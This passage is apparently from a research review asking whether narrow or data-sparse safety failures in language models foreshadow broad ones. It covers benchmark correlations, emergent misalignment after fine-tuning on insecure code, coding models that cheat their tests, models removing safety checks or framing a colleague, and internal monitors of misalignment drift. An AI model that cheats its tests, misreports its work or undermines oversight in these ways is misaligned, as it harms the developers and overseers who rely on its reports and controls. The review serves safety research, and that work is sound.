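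The researchers then examined what predicted whether two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests would rank models similarly. Whether both tests used an AI judge was a strong predictor. After the researchers accounted for that, whether both tests covered the same subject no longer improved the prediction. When they divided the tests into three formats instead of two, a shared subject did improve the prediction, but about half as much as a shared format.

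If bias tests measured what they were meant to measure, two tests of gender bias should rank models more similarly than a gender-bias test and a racial-bias test do. Desai and colleagues found that results depended more on who had designed the test than on which bias it was meant to measure. The gender and race versions of the same benchmark ranked models more similarly than two different tests of gender bias did.

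A test can also measure ability when it is supposed to measure alignment. One widely used bias test, BBQ, describes two people in an ambiguous situation and asks a question that the text does not answer. A biased model may pick the person who fits a stereotype, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests.

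A developer comparing a data-sparse domain with a data-rich one should use the same test format and judge in both, so that any difference is less likely to come from the test itself. They should also be cautious about a high correlation between two different failures if the same judge scored both.

### What counts as a failure

Models that do better on some safety tests tend to do worse on others. Desai and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that only look dangerous. A model that refuses too much does well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. Averaging the two scores could therefore hide both refusing too much and refusing too little.

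Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar flaw in R-Judge, which asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, calculated here for the unsafe label. If a share p of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" will score

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

In R-Judge, p is 0.527, so the score is 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though they could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

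AgentHarm has a different weakness, which is that it counts an agent as safe if it tries to complete a harmful task and fails. Among 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89. Some of that score may come from harmful tasks it tried and failed to complete. In AgentDojo, by contrast, capability can make a model look worse. Three models had the maximum failure score, which Li and colleagues attribute to the models being capable agents that follow every instruction they find, including the planted ones.

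Capability can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse the correlation between two tests. In Wang and colleagues' study, models with more knowledge completed more ordinary tasks (correlation 0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers increased the number of models from 21 to 40, and the change could be due to chance.

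The same study has a clearer example of a small sample producing a misleading correlation. With seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm seemed to do worse at recognising safe records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Wang and colleagues then drew random groups of seven from the 18, and in a quarter of them the correlation was at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. A developer with seven versions of a model could easily find a strong correlation between a Swahili test and an English one that would disappear with more versions.

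The strongest link in the study was between two tests of the same kind of failure, helping with harmful requests. After adjusting for knowledge, safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The estimate is based on 19 models, and it ranged from 0.17 to 0.97 when the researchers resampled the developers.

### The same failure in different subjects

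Failing one test better predicts failing another when both test for the same misbehaviour and only the subject changes. AgentDojo tests whether models obey planted instructions in several simulated workplaces, including a bank and a travel service. In the four workplaces for which Li and colleagues had enough data, a model that obeyed the instructions in one usually obeyed them in the others. The models' rankings were similar across the four, with values of 0.76 to 0.92 on Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings.

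Zhang and colleagues found much the same for harmful requests. They applied factor analysis to 18 types of harm and found that the first factor was 7.4 times as large as the second. They conclude that models refuse different kinds of harmful request mainly through one shared mechanism. On their second collection of requests, the first factor was only 3.3 times as large as the second, just above their chosen cut-off of 3. Grok's unusually high failure rates may also have made the first factor larger.

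Failure rates can differ widely between domains even when models rank in the same order in each. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, asked five open models to help with seven kinds of wrongdoing, using 20 scenarios for each. Average compliance ranged from 14.7% for human trafficking to 85.7% for designing surveillance systems. Google's Gemma 3 complied with 8% of trafficking requests and 93% of surveillance requests.

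The order of the five models was nevertheless fairly stable across subjects. Llama 3.3 complied least overall, at 16.0%, and Mistral Nemo most, at 57.4%. The average correlation between their rankings in different subjects was 0.68, and all 21 correlations were positive. Bugaud calculates that all 21 would be positive by chance less than once in two million times. That calculation treats the correlations as independent, but they all come from the same five models, so the evidence is weaker than the calculation implies.

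The subject of a request accounted for 36% of the variation in compliance, while the choice of model accounted for only 15%. Another 26% came from differences between scenarios on the same subject. Among labour abuse scenarios, the models never helped to exploit migrants but helped to monitor workers 84% of the time. Llama 3.3, the safest model on average, complied with 5% of trafficking requests but 52% of surveillance requests.

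The models complied most often with requests about surveillance and scientific fraud, which have fewer dedicated criminal laws than the other subjects. These two subjects may also be data-sparse in the sense that they appear less often in safety training, but Bugaud lists training data as only one of several possible explanations. If it is the right one, the results suggest a gap limited to the poorly covered subjects, since the models refused most requests in the others.

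Five commercial models complied far less often but showed a similar pattern. GPT-4.1 helped with 35% each of the requests about scientific fraud and surveillance, and with none about corruption or elections. Bugaud tested these models through GitHub's coding tool, which adds its own instructions and filters, so the results reflect the tool as well as the models.

A developer that finds a high failure rate in one subject can therefore reasonably expect its model to do worse than other models in a second subject, but the failure rate there may be different, or even zero.

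### Do safety tests predict misbehaviour after further training?

All of these correlations compare scores from roughly the same time. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, came closer to testing prediction over time. They took 11 small models that already had scores on seven safety benchmarks and gave them further reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. They then checked whether the benchmark scores predicted which models would learn to do harm.

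The reward was another AI model's estimate of how satisfied a user would be. Half of the simulated users were easily swayed or wanted approval for a bad idea, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. The other half were more cautious. A model could earn a high reward by encouraging the first group, but it could also do so harmlessly, for example by asking them questions. The researchers recorded

harm gap = harm score with easily swayed users − harm score with other users

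and used the largest gap that each model reached in training. They repeated this in three settings: a therapy chatbot, a general chatbot that gives advice, and a chatbot that discusses politics. The table shows Spearman correlations with the harm gap for four of the seven benchmarks, along with capability and size. On the benchmarks, higher scores are safer, so a useful test should have a negative correlation.

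| Known before training | Therapy | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy benchmark | 0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| DiscrimEval (discrimination) | −0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Jailbreak benchmark | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Machiavelli (unethical choices in games) | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| General capability | −0.63 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Model size | −0.84 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Three of the 21 correlations between a benchmark and the harm gap were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Two of the three involved DiscrimEval. Models with safer DiscrimEval scores became less harmful as therapists but more harmful in political discussions, so a developer could not have known in advance whether a safer score predicted more or less harm.

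The sycophancy benchmark predicted harm well in the advice setting, where a model had to infer from a user's writing style that the user wanted approval. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that the benchmark measures a similar tendency. But capability predicted harm in that setting slightly better, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlations do not show whether the sycophancy score would improve predictions of harm for a developer who already knew each model's capability.

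Size and capability did not reliably predict harm either. Larger models were less harmful as therapists but more harmful in the other two settings. When the researchers changed the advice chatbot's instructions to say it was a therapist, the link between size and greater harm, which had looked strong, disappeared.

Safety training offered some protection in the therapy setting. Chat models with about 7 billion parameters showed little or no harm, while two models of that size without safety training became roughly as harmful as the smallest chat models. Most of the benchmarks did not measure whatever provided that protection.

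Testing the models in the therapy setting before training would not have given much warning. Three Qwen models started with a harm gap of zero. The one with 4 billion parameters showed no increase for the first half of training, but its gap then rose sharply above those of the two smallest Qwen models. The two largest stayed much safer.

The experiment used simulated users, and its models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. It also compared different models, whereas a developer would usually want to forecast how one model will change. On this evidence, a safety test is most likely to predict the effects of further training when it measures the behavior that the training will reward. A developer would still have to check that the test predicts those effects better than the model's size or capability does.

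## When training causes a narrow failure, does it come before the broad one?

Researchers can train a model to misbehave at a narrow task, save copies of it during training, and test each copy on unrelated questions. Experiments on emergent misalignment work this way. They offer unusually direct evidence on whether a narrow failure is an early sign of a broad one, because comparing finished models cannot show which failure came first.

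### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model expressed willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although the training data mentioned neither.

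As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on secure code. It did not become misaligned, so neither fine-tuning itself nor practice at coding explains the change. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, but only 6% of the time to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

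Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with one set of correct answers, one of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o was trained on bad advice about cars and then suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and a person checking the data is less likely to notice them.

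A model trained on good data is not always a clean control. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that training on even the most upvoted answers from an online chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted answers caused more. Wang and colleagues also saw misaligned answers after training GPT-4o on harmless material written by people, but these came mostly from models that had become partly incoherent. When they excluded those models, misalignment fell below 1%. Without a comparison like this, researchers could mistake general damage from fine-tuning for a narrow failure that has spread.

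### Why a narrow task is not a data-sparse domain

Python is among the subjects pretraining covers best, and these experiments add thousands of bad examples to it. In a data-sparse domain, a model more often misbehaves because it has seen too few good examples. Giving a harmful answer in Swahili also doesn't change the model unless a developer later trains on that answer, so the failure doesn't spread to English the way the effects of training on insecure code spread to questions about money or power.

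The experiments are still relevant because they show that a model's conduct in unrelated domains can depend on the same internal mechanisms. Damage to those mechanisms might therefore show up first in one domain and later in another. The experiments also suggest how training could spread a fault from a sparse domain to others. Wang and colleagues warn that if developers cannot detect cheating in some domains, training will reward wrong answers there, and the habit may spread. They are referring to tasks too difficult for people to check, but the same could happen in a language that few of a developer's reviewers can read.

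The share of bad data matters too. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in a set of 6,000, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. A few faulty Swahili examples in a large dataset would fall far below either level. But Wang and colleagues do not treat 25% as a safe limit, because other researchers have deliberately corrupted models with much smaller shares of bad data.

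### Models that learn to cheat

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the bad answers themselves. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied a more natural case, in which models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks like those the company uses in production. The researchers first told the models about possible cheats, either in their instructions or through extra training on documents that described them. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also reasoned about undesirable goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to undermine human oversight.

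Few people outside Anthropic could examine its models or training tasks, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open tasks and four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. In one version, the researchers told the models how to cheat and asked them not to. All four still learned to cheat under most training settings, but they did not consistently become broadly misaligned. The table shows the results for the Olmo models that had learned about the cheats from documents.

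| Model and run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the test on framing a colleague, the model assists a trading firm, learns that the firm will expand its AI programme if one more human manager breaks the rules, and then has a chance to invent a violation. This scenario accounts for about 85% of the average misalignment in the first Olmo 7B run, so the misalignment was less broad than the average suggests. The comparison model, trained the same way but with the cheats disabled, also became more misaligned. In another version of the experiment, GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less misaligned.

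Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. After 24 training steps, the model was cheating almost every time. Its misalignment score, an average of ten measures on which 1 is the worst result, was between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs.

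The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Two models can therefore share a narrow failure but differ in their broader behavior, and a developer who measured only how often each model cheated would have missed the difference.

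Whether a failure appears to have spread can also depend on the tests used. Wang and colleagues examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that cheated on about 80% of coding tasks by the end of training. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, which looks for malicious intent and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. But it had become more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of its goal.

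### Which failure appears first?

Schreiber and Goldstein tracked the order of the two failures most closely. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They also trained a matching copy of each model on secure code, and repeated both runs with a different random seed. At regular intervals they measured how well each model had learned to write insecure code and how it completed 240 unfinished sentences on other subjects. When a sentence began with a friend's betrayal, the DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code ended the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting.

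A model counted as broadly misaligned once its completions were significantly worse than those of the copy trained on secure code. This happened in seven of the 24 runs.

| Model and run | Last step before broad misalignment (of 40) | Insecure-code skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
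| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

In these runs, the narrow failure came first. On average, the models had learned 93% of the narrow task before broad misalignment appeared. A developer who stopped training just before that point could have kept most of what the model had learned and avoided the broad failure.

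But in the other 17 runs, training on insecure code did not lead to broad misalignment. Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their runs, and three more did so in one. A developer who took insecure code as a warning of broad misalignment would have been right in 7 of the 24 runs, or 29%, and could not have told which seven, because every run had the same bad training. Model size was more informative. It correlated with the severity of misalignment at 0.67, and only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned in both runs.

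The order can also reverse. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the same models TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Truthfulness declined significantly in 13 runs, and in 11 of these the decline began after the model had learned nearly all of the narrow task. But in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, it began when the model had learned only 5.9% of the task, and in one run of Llama-3.1-70B, it began before the model had measurably learned any. With so many tests at so many points in training, an isolated early decline could be due to chance. Schreiber and Goldstein instead suggest that some models learn a general lesson, such as being deceptive, and that insecure code is just one result.

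The subject of the bad data also affects the timing. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became broadly misaligned, at 38.6% progress on average, compared with 93% for code. Medical advice is much closer than code to the test, which includes questions about harm and human safety, so part of the apparent spread may be the medical failure itself. Truthfulness, which is less closely related to the medical training, still declined late. A failure may therefore give the least warning about the domains most similar to it, because those fail at almost the same time.

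Wang and colleagues found a similar order when they varied the amount of bad data rather than the length of training. Models began to write more vulnerable code than normal at a slightly lower share of insecure training code than it took to produce broader misbehaviour. Because each mixture was used to train a separate model, the result shows that the narrow failure needs less bad data, but it does not directly show that the failure appears earlier in the training of a single model.

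In other experiments, the narrow and broad failures appeared at or nearly the same time. In Jose and Stastny's runs, misalignment rose as cheating began. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Phi models on several kinds of bad data and found that misalignment usually grew as the model's errors on the narrow data fell. They tried several schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but none produced a model that learned the narrow data as well as the others and was meaningfully better aligned.

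Part of this disagreement may come from how researchers define the start of a failure. If misalignment grows gradually, a test that counts it only once the difference is statistically significant will record a late start. Zhang and colleagues also used data such as risky financial advice, which is closer to their test questions than code is. The late onset that Schreiber and Goldstein measured may therefore be typical of insecure code in large models, but it is not a general rule for narrow failures.

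### Looking for a signal inside the model

The earliest sign of trouble may be a change inside the model, before its behaviour changes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that training on a flawed reward can give a model an internal ability to exploit that reward before it openly cheats. If such internal changes come before misbehaviour, developers could monitor for them directly.

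Wang and colleagues looked for such changes in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared the activity of each of its 2.1 million features before and after training on bad data and kept the 1,000 that looked most promising. They then strengthened or weakened these to see which ones changed the model's behaviour. Ten features affected misalignment most strongly.

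The most influential of the ten features responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced misbehaviour.

Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code then rewards acting like a bad character, because doing so makes insecure code more likely. Such a character would also lie and break the law, so the model behaves worse in other domains too. In support, they found that strengthening the feature in the original model, without any fine-tuning, made the wrong answers in the training data more probable.

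This would explain why one narrow habit can affect so much else. It also suggests that developers should worry most about failures in a sparse domain, such as harmful answers in Khmer, when the persona feature is unusually active, because those failures are more likely to have a cause that also affects English. If a model gives harmful answers in Khmer because it has seen few refusals in that language, the feature may not be involved, and English may be safe. Researchers have not yet compared these two kinds of failure in low-resource languages.

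The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose as the share of bad data increased further. OpenAI has proposed using such signals as an early warning system during training.

The model trained on 5% bad data did not later become misaligned; the misaligned model was a separate one trained on more bad data. The feature would therefore be a useful warning for a developer who plans to keep training on the same contaminated data, because it shows that the data are pushing the model in a bad direction. It does not show that the model will get worse if training stops.

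The toxic persona feature also detected a problem that the main test had missed. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% for misalignment on that test, but the feature was more active in it than in a comparison model, and other tests found more deception. However, the feature was not very active in models that gave misaligned answers after training on material written by people, so a developer who relied on it alone would have missed those models.

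Wang and colleagues had advantages that a developer might lack. They already knew which misbehaviour to look for, had questions that reliably produced it, and compared models before and after a short period of training. Finding an unknown failure after months of training on many kinds of data would be much harder.

### A monitor built from seven traits

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that checks a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning. It tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

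They found a direction for each trait much as Aziz and colleagues found one for harm. For harmlessness, they gave the original model five instructions to be safe and five to ignore safety, each combined with 30 questions. The direction d points from the model's average internal activity when told to ignore safety to its average when told to be safe.

Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the partly trained model and averaged its activity. The drift along each trait is

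drift = [h(k) − h(0)] · d ÷ ‖h(0)‖

where h(k) is the average activity at training step k and h(0) is the average before training. A negative drift along harmlessness means that the model has moved toward the activity it had when told to ignore safety. At each point in training, the monitor therefore has seven numbers to work with, one for each trait.

The researchers fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, and measured how often each partly trained model gave misaligned answers. They then trained a statistical model to estimate that rate from the seven drifts. The monitor raises an alarm when the estimated rate exceeds 6%.

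They tested the monitor on three datasets that were new to it, with 468 saved copies of models, called checkpoints. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones. Its AUC (AUROC in the paper) was 0.989, where 1 is perfect.

Simpler signals did worse. A monitor that used only the training loss missed 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints. A monitor that used seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, in place of the original seven missed 36.9%.

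The monitor's estimate of misalignment also reflected more than how much a model had changed. In a further test, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, sensible answers caused 72% as much drift as dangerous ones, but the monitor's estimate was only 21% as high. None of the models trained on sensible answers gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time.

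### Detecting a failure and forecasting one

An AUC of 0.989 measures how well the monitor recognises misalignment that is already present, so it doesn't show that the monitor gives early warning. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are misaligned at step 10, 3% at step 20, 8% at step 30 and 20% at step 40. If the model counts as misaligned above 6%, a perfect detector would raise its first alarm at step 30. Its AUC would be 1, but its lead time would be zero. A forecaster would have to raise the alarm at step 10 or 20, and stay silent in another run that reached 3% and went no higher.

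The monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built behaves mostly like the detector. Misalignment crossed the 6% threshold in 24 of their test runs.

| First alarm | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before misalignment crossed the threshold | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| After misalignment crossed the threshold | 4 |

The monitor's average lead time was 0.4 training steps, and the median was zero. The longest average lead time was 10 steps, the interval between checkpoints, for Llama trained on risky financial advice. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run full behavioural tests, rather than as a source of advance warning.

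Such a monitor can still save time. If a developer can run behavioural tests only once every 100 steps, checking the monitor every ten steps could reveal a failure up to 90 steps sooner than the next test would, although the failure would already have begun.

The seven drifts show some signs of predicting later misalignment. All five false alarms came from runs that later crossed the threshold. The standard accuracy figures count these alarms as errors, even though a developer would have welcomed them. Researchers could test this further by training the monitor to predict the misalignment rate 20 or 50 steps ahead, instead of the current rate, and checking whether it does better than a forecast based only on the rate so far.

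The monitor is also less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. After they recalibrated it with examples from that model, it missed 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. When they removed harmful advice and then extreme sports from its calibration data, it missed 68.0% of dangerous checkpoints. A developer would therefore need examples of comparable failures before the monitor could detect new ones, and such examples are hard to get in a data-sparse domain.

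### Does good behaviour spread too?

Repairs can also spread from one domain to others. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all of its broad misalignment. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but the model retrained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who tested only ordinary conversation would have missed this remaining narrow failure.

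Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour spreads in a model that no one had deliberately damaged. They replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with health conversations and rewarded the model for good conduct in them. They compared the result with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The other 95% of the data was the same for both models. They then ran 19 tests unrelated to health. The table shows four, scored so that higher is better.

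| Test | Ordinary training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% |
| Alignment questions | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% |

The health-trained model did better on 17 of the 19 tests and gained an average of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and so was one decline. The gain on general misalignment could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). In a related experiment, the researchers rewarded good conduct in many subjects but left out health and science, and the model still improved across ten tests of health and mental health.

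These gains spread further than the repairs in low-resource languages, where SeaLLM-v2 and Sarvam-M did well mainly in the languages their developers had targeted. One possible reason is that Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded general traits such as truthfulness and caution, which apply in any domain, even though the added data were about health. Health is a well-covered subject, so the experiment does not show that good training in a data-sparse domain would spread as far. The results show that good behaviour spread, but they compare the models only at the end of training, so they do not show whether it appeared in health conversations first.

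Other attempts to spread good behaviour have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, and another on documents about AI systems that choose to behave badly. The effects of both kinds of training weakened as the tests became less like the documents. The two models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but in more realistic conversations the differences were mostly small and inconsistent. In agentic tests, neither model differed significantly on average from a model trained on no such documents.

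Before a model learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny tried to protect it from becoming misaligned by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a legitimate way to help developers find flaws. The model then expressed this view in direct questioning, in related tasks and under hostile challenge. This gave good reason to expect that learning to cheat would not make it misaligned, but that forecast was wrong. After the same reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not read the documents.

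## Which past niche failures foreshadowed general ones, and which stayed local?

Laboratory experiments can show which of two failures appears first, but researchers choose which failures to study. Outside the laboratory, people usually notice that a small failure came before a large one only after the large one has happened. Four well-known cases are documented well enough to check what linked the small failure to the large one.

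| Niche failure | What followed | Was the niche data-sparse? |
|---|---|---|
| A ChatGPT personality that kept mentioning goblins (2025–2026) | The habit spread to other settings and later models | No |
| A boat-racing agent that scored points without finishing (2016) | Coding models that cheat on tests (2025–2026) | No |
| Agreement with users' opinions in research tests (2022–2023) | The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew (April 2025) | Not in pretraining |
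| Odd replies to rare strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" (2023) | The same fault in later models, still limited to rare strings | Yes |

A niche that few people use or study is not necessarily data-sparse, because training may still cover it heavily.

### Goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

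The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis led to the cause. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of these, called Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". A Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as any other response:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI used a reward during training to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

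OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The habit could also reach later models because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for further training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

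The behaviour spread in this documented case, but the niche was not data-sparse. Nerdy had a small share of use and its own reward in training. The fault came from what that training rewarded, not from a shortage of examples. The case resembles the experiments on emergent misalignment in this respect, although the habit was harmless.

The rise could still have been easier to see in the niche. Suppose that one in 100 Nerdy responses and one in 7,800 other responses mentioned a goblin, and that both rates then doubled at the same time. A tester who read 1,000 responses of each kind before and after the increase would expect the number of Nerdy responses mentioning a goblin to rise from 10 to 20, but would probably find no goblins in the other responses either time.

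OpenAI found the general problem before the niche one. Staff noticed the rise in goblin mentions across ChatGPT in November and connected it to the Nerdy personality only months later. The November figures are not broken down by personality, so they cannot show whether Nerdy was already far ahead. Studying Nerdy eventually helped OpenAI diagnose the problem, but too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which also covers raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, and makes an exception only when a creature is clearly relevant to the user's question.

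### From a boat race to coding tests

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and they had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players.

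DeepMind (2020) treats the case as an example of reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, a potential-based reward for moving from position s to position s′ is

F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ(s) measures how close s is to the goal. An agent that travels in a circle ends where it began, so its gains and losses cancel out and the circle earns nothing. The boat gained points for each target and lost none for turning back, so circling paid better than racing.

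The agent had already found a better way to earn the reward than the one its designers intended, so more practice would not have corrected the behavior. CoastRunners was therefore a small niche but not a data-sparse one.

In 2025 and 2026, coding models exploited their rewards in a similar way. In training experiments by Jose, Stastny and others, models learned to pass tests without solving the problems, and some became more broadly misaligned. Researchers had made cheating possible or even easy in some of these tasks, so the results do not show how often coding models cheat in ordinary use.

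In both cases, the general cause was that developers rewarded something easier to measure than what they wanted. They used the score as a proxy for finishing the race, and passing the tests as a proxy for writing a correct program. This shared cause is the only reason the first failure was evidence about the second, since the boat and the coding models are separate systems built years apart and nothing carried over between them.

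Clark and Amodei drew that conclusion at the time, writing that designers often cannot specify exactly what an agent should do and fall back on imperfect measures, which can lead to "undesired or even dangerous actions". This is the clearest advance prediction in the four histories, made about nine years before the coding results. But they did not say what kind of system would fail, how often or by when. A developer in 2024 could have learned from their warning that coding models might exploit their tests, but not which models would or how often.

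The prediction also rested on an argument about training with rewards. A single clear example was enough to illustrate that argument, regardless of how often game-playing agents misbehaved. A failure in a data-sparse domain could support a similar argument if developers knew its cause and could show that the same cause was present in English chat.

### Sycophancy before the GPT-4o update

Clark and Amodei suggested human feedback as one remedy, and a little of it might have stopped the boat from going in circles. Human feedback later became a standard part of training chatbots, but it also turned out to be an imperfect measure.

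In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports a similar trend in Google's PaLM models, on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. Sycophancy increased by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by another 10.0% from there to the 540-billion-parameter model. Training the models to follow instructions also increased it.

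In October 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest predictors of whether people would prefer an answer. This gave developers a reason to expect that a model trained to win approval would learn to agree with users.

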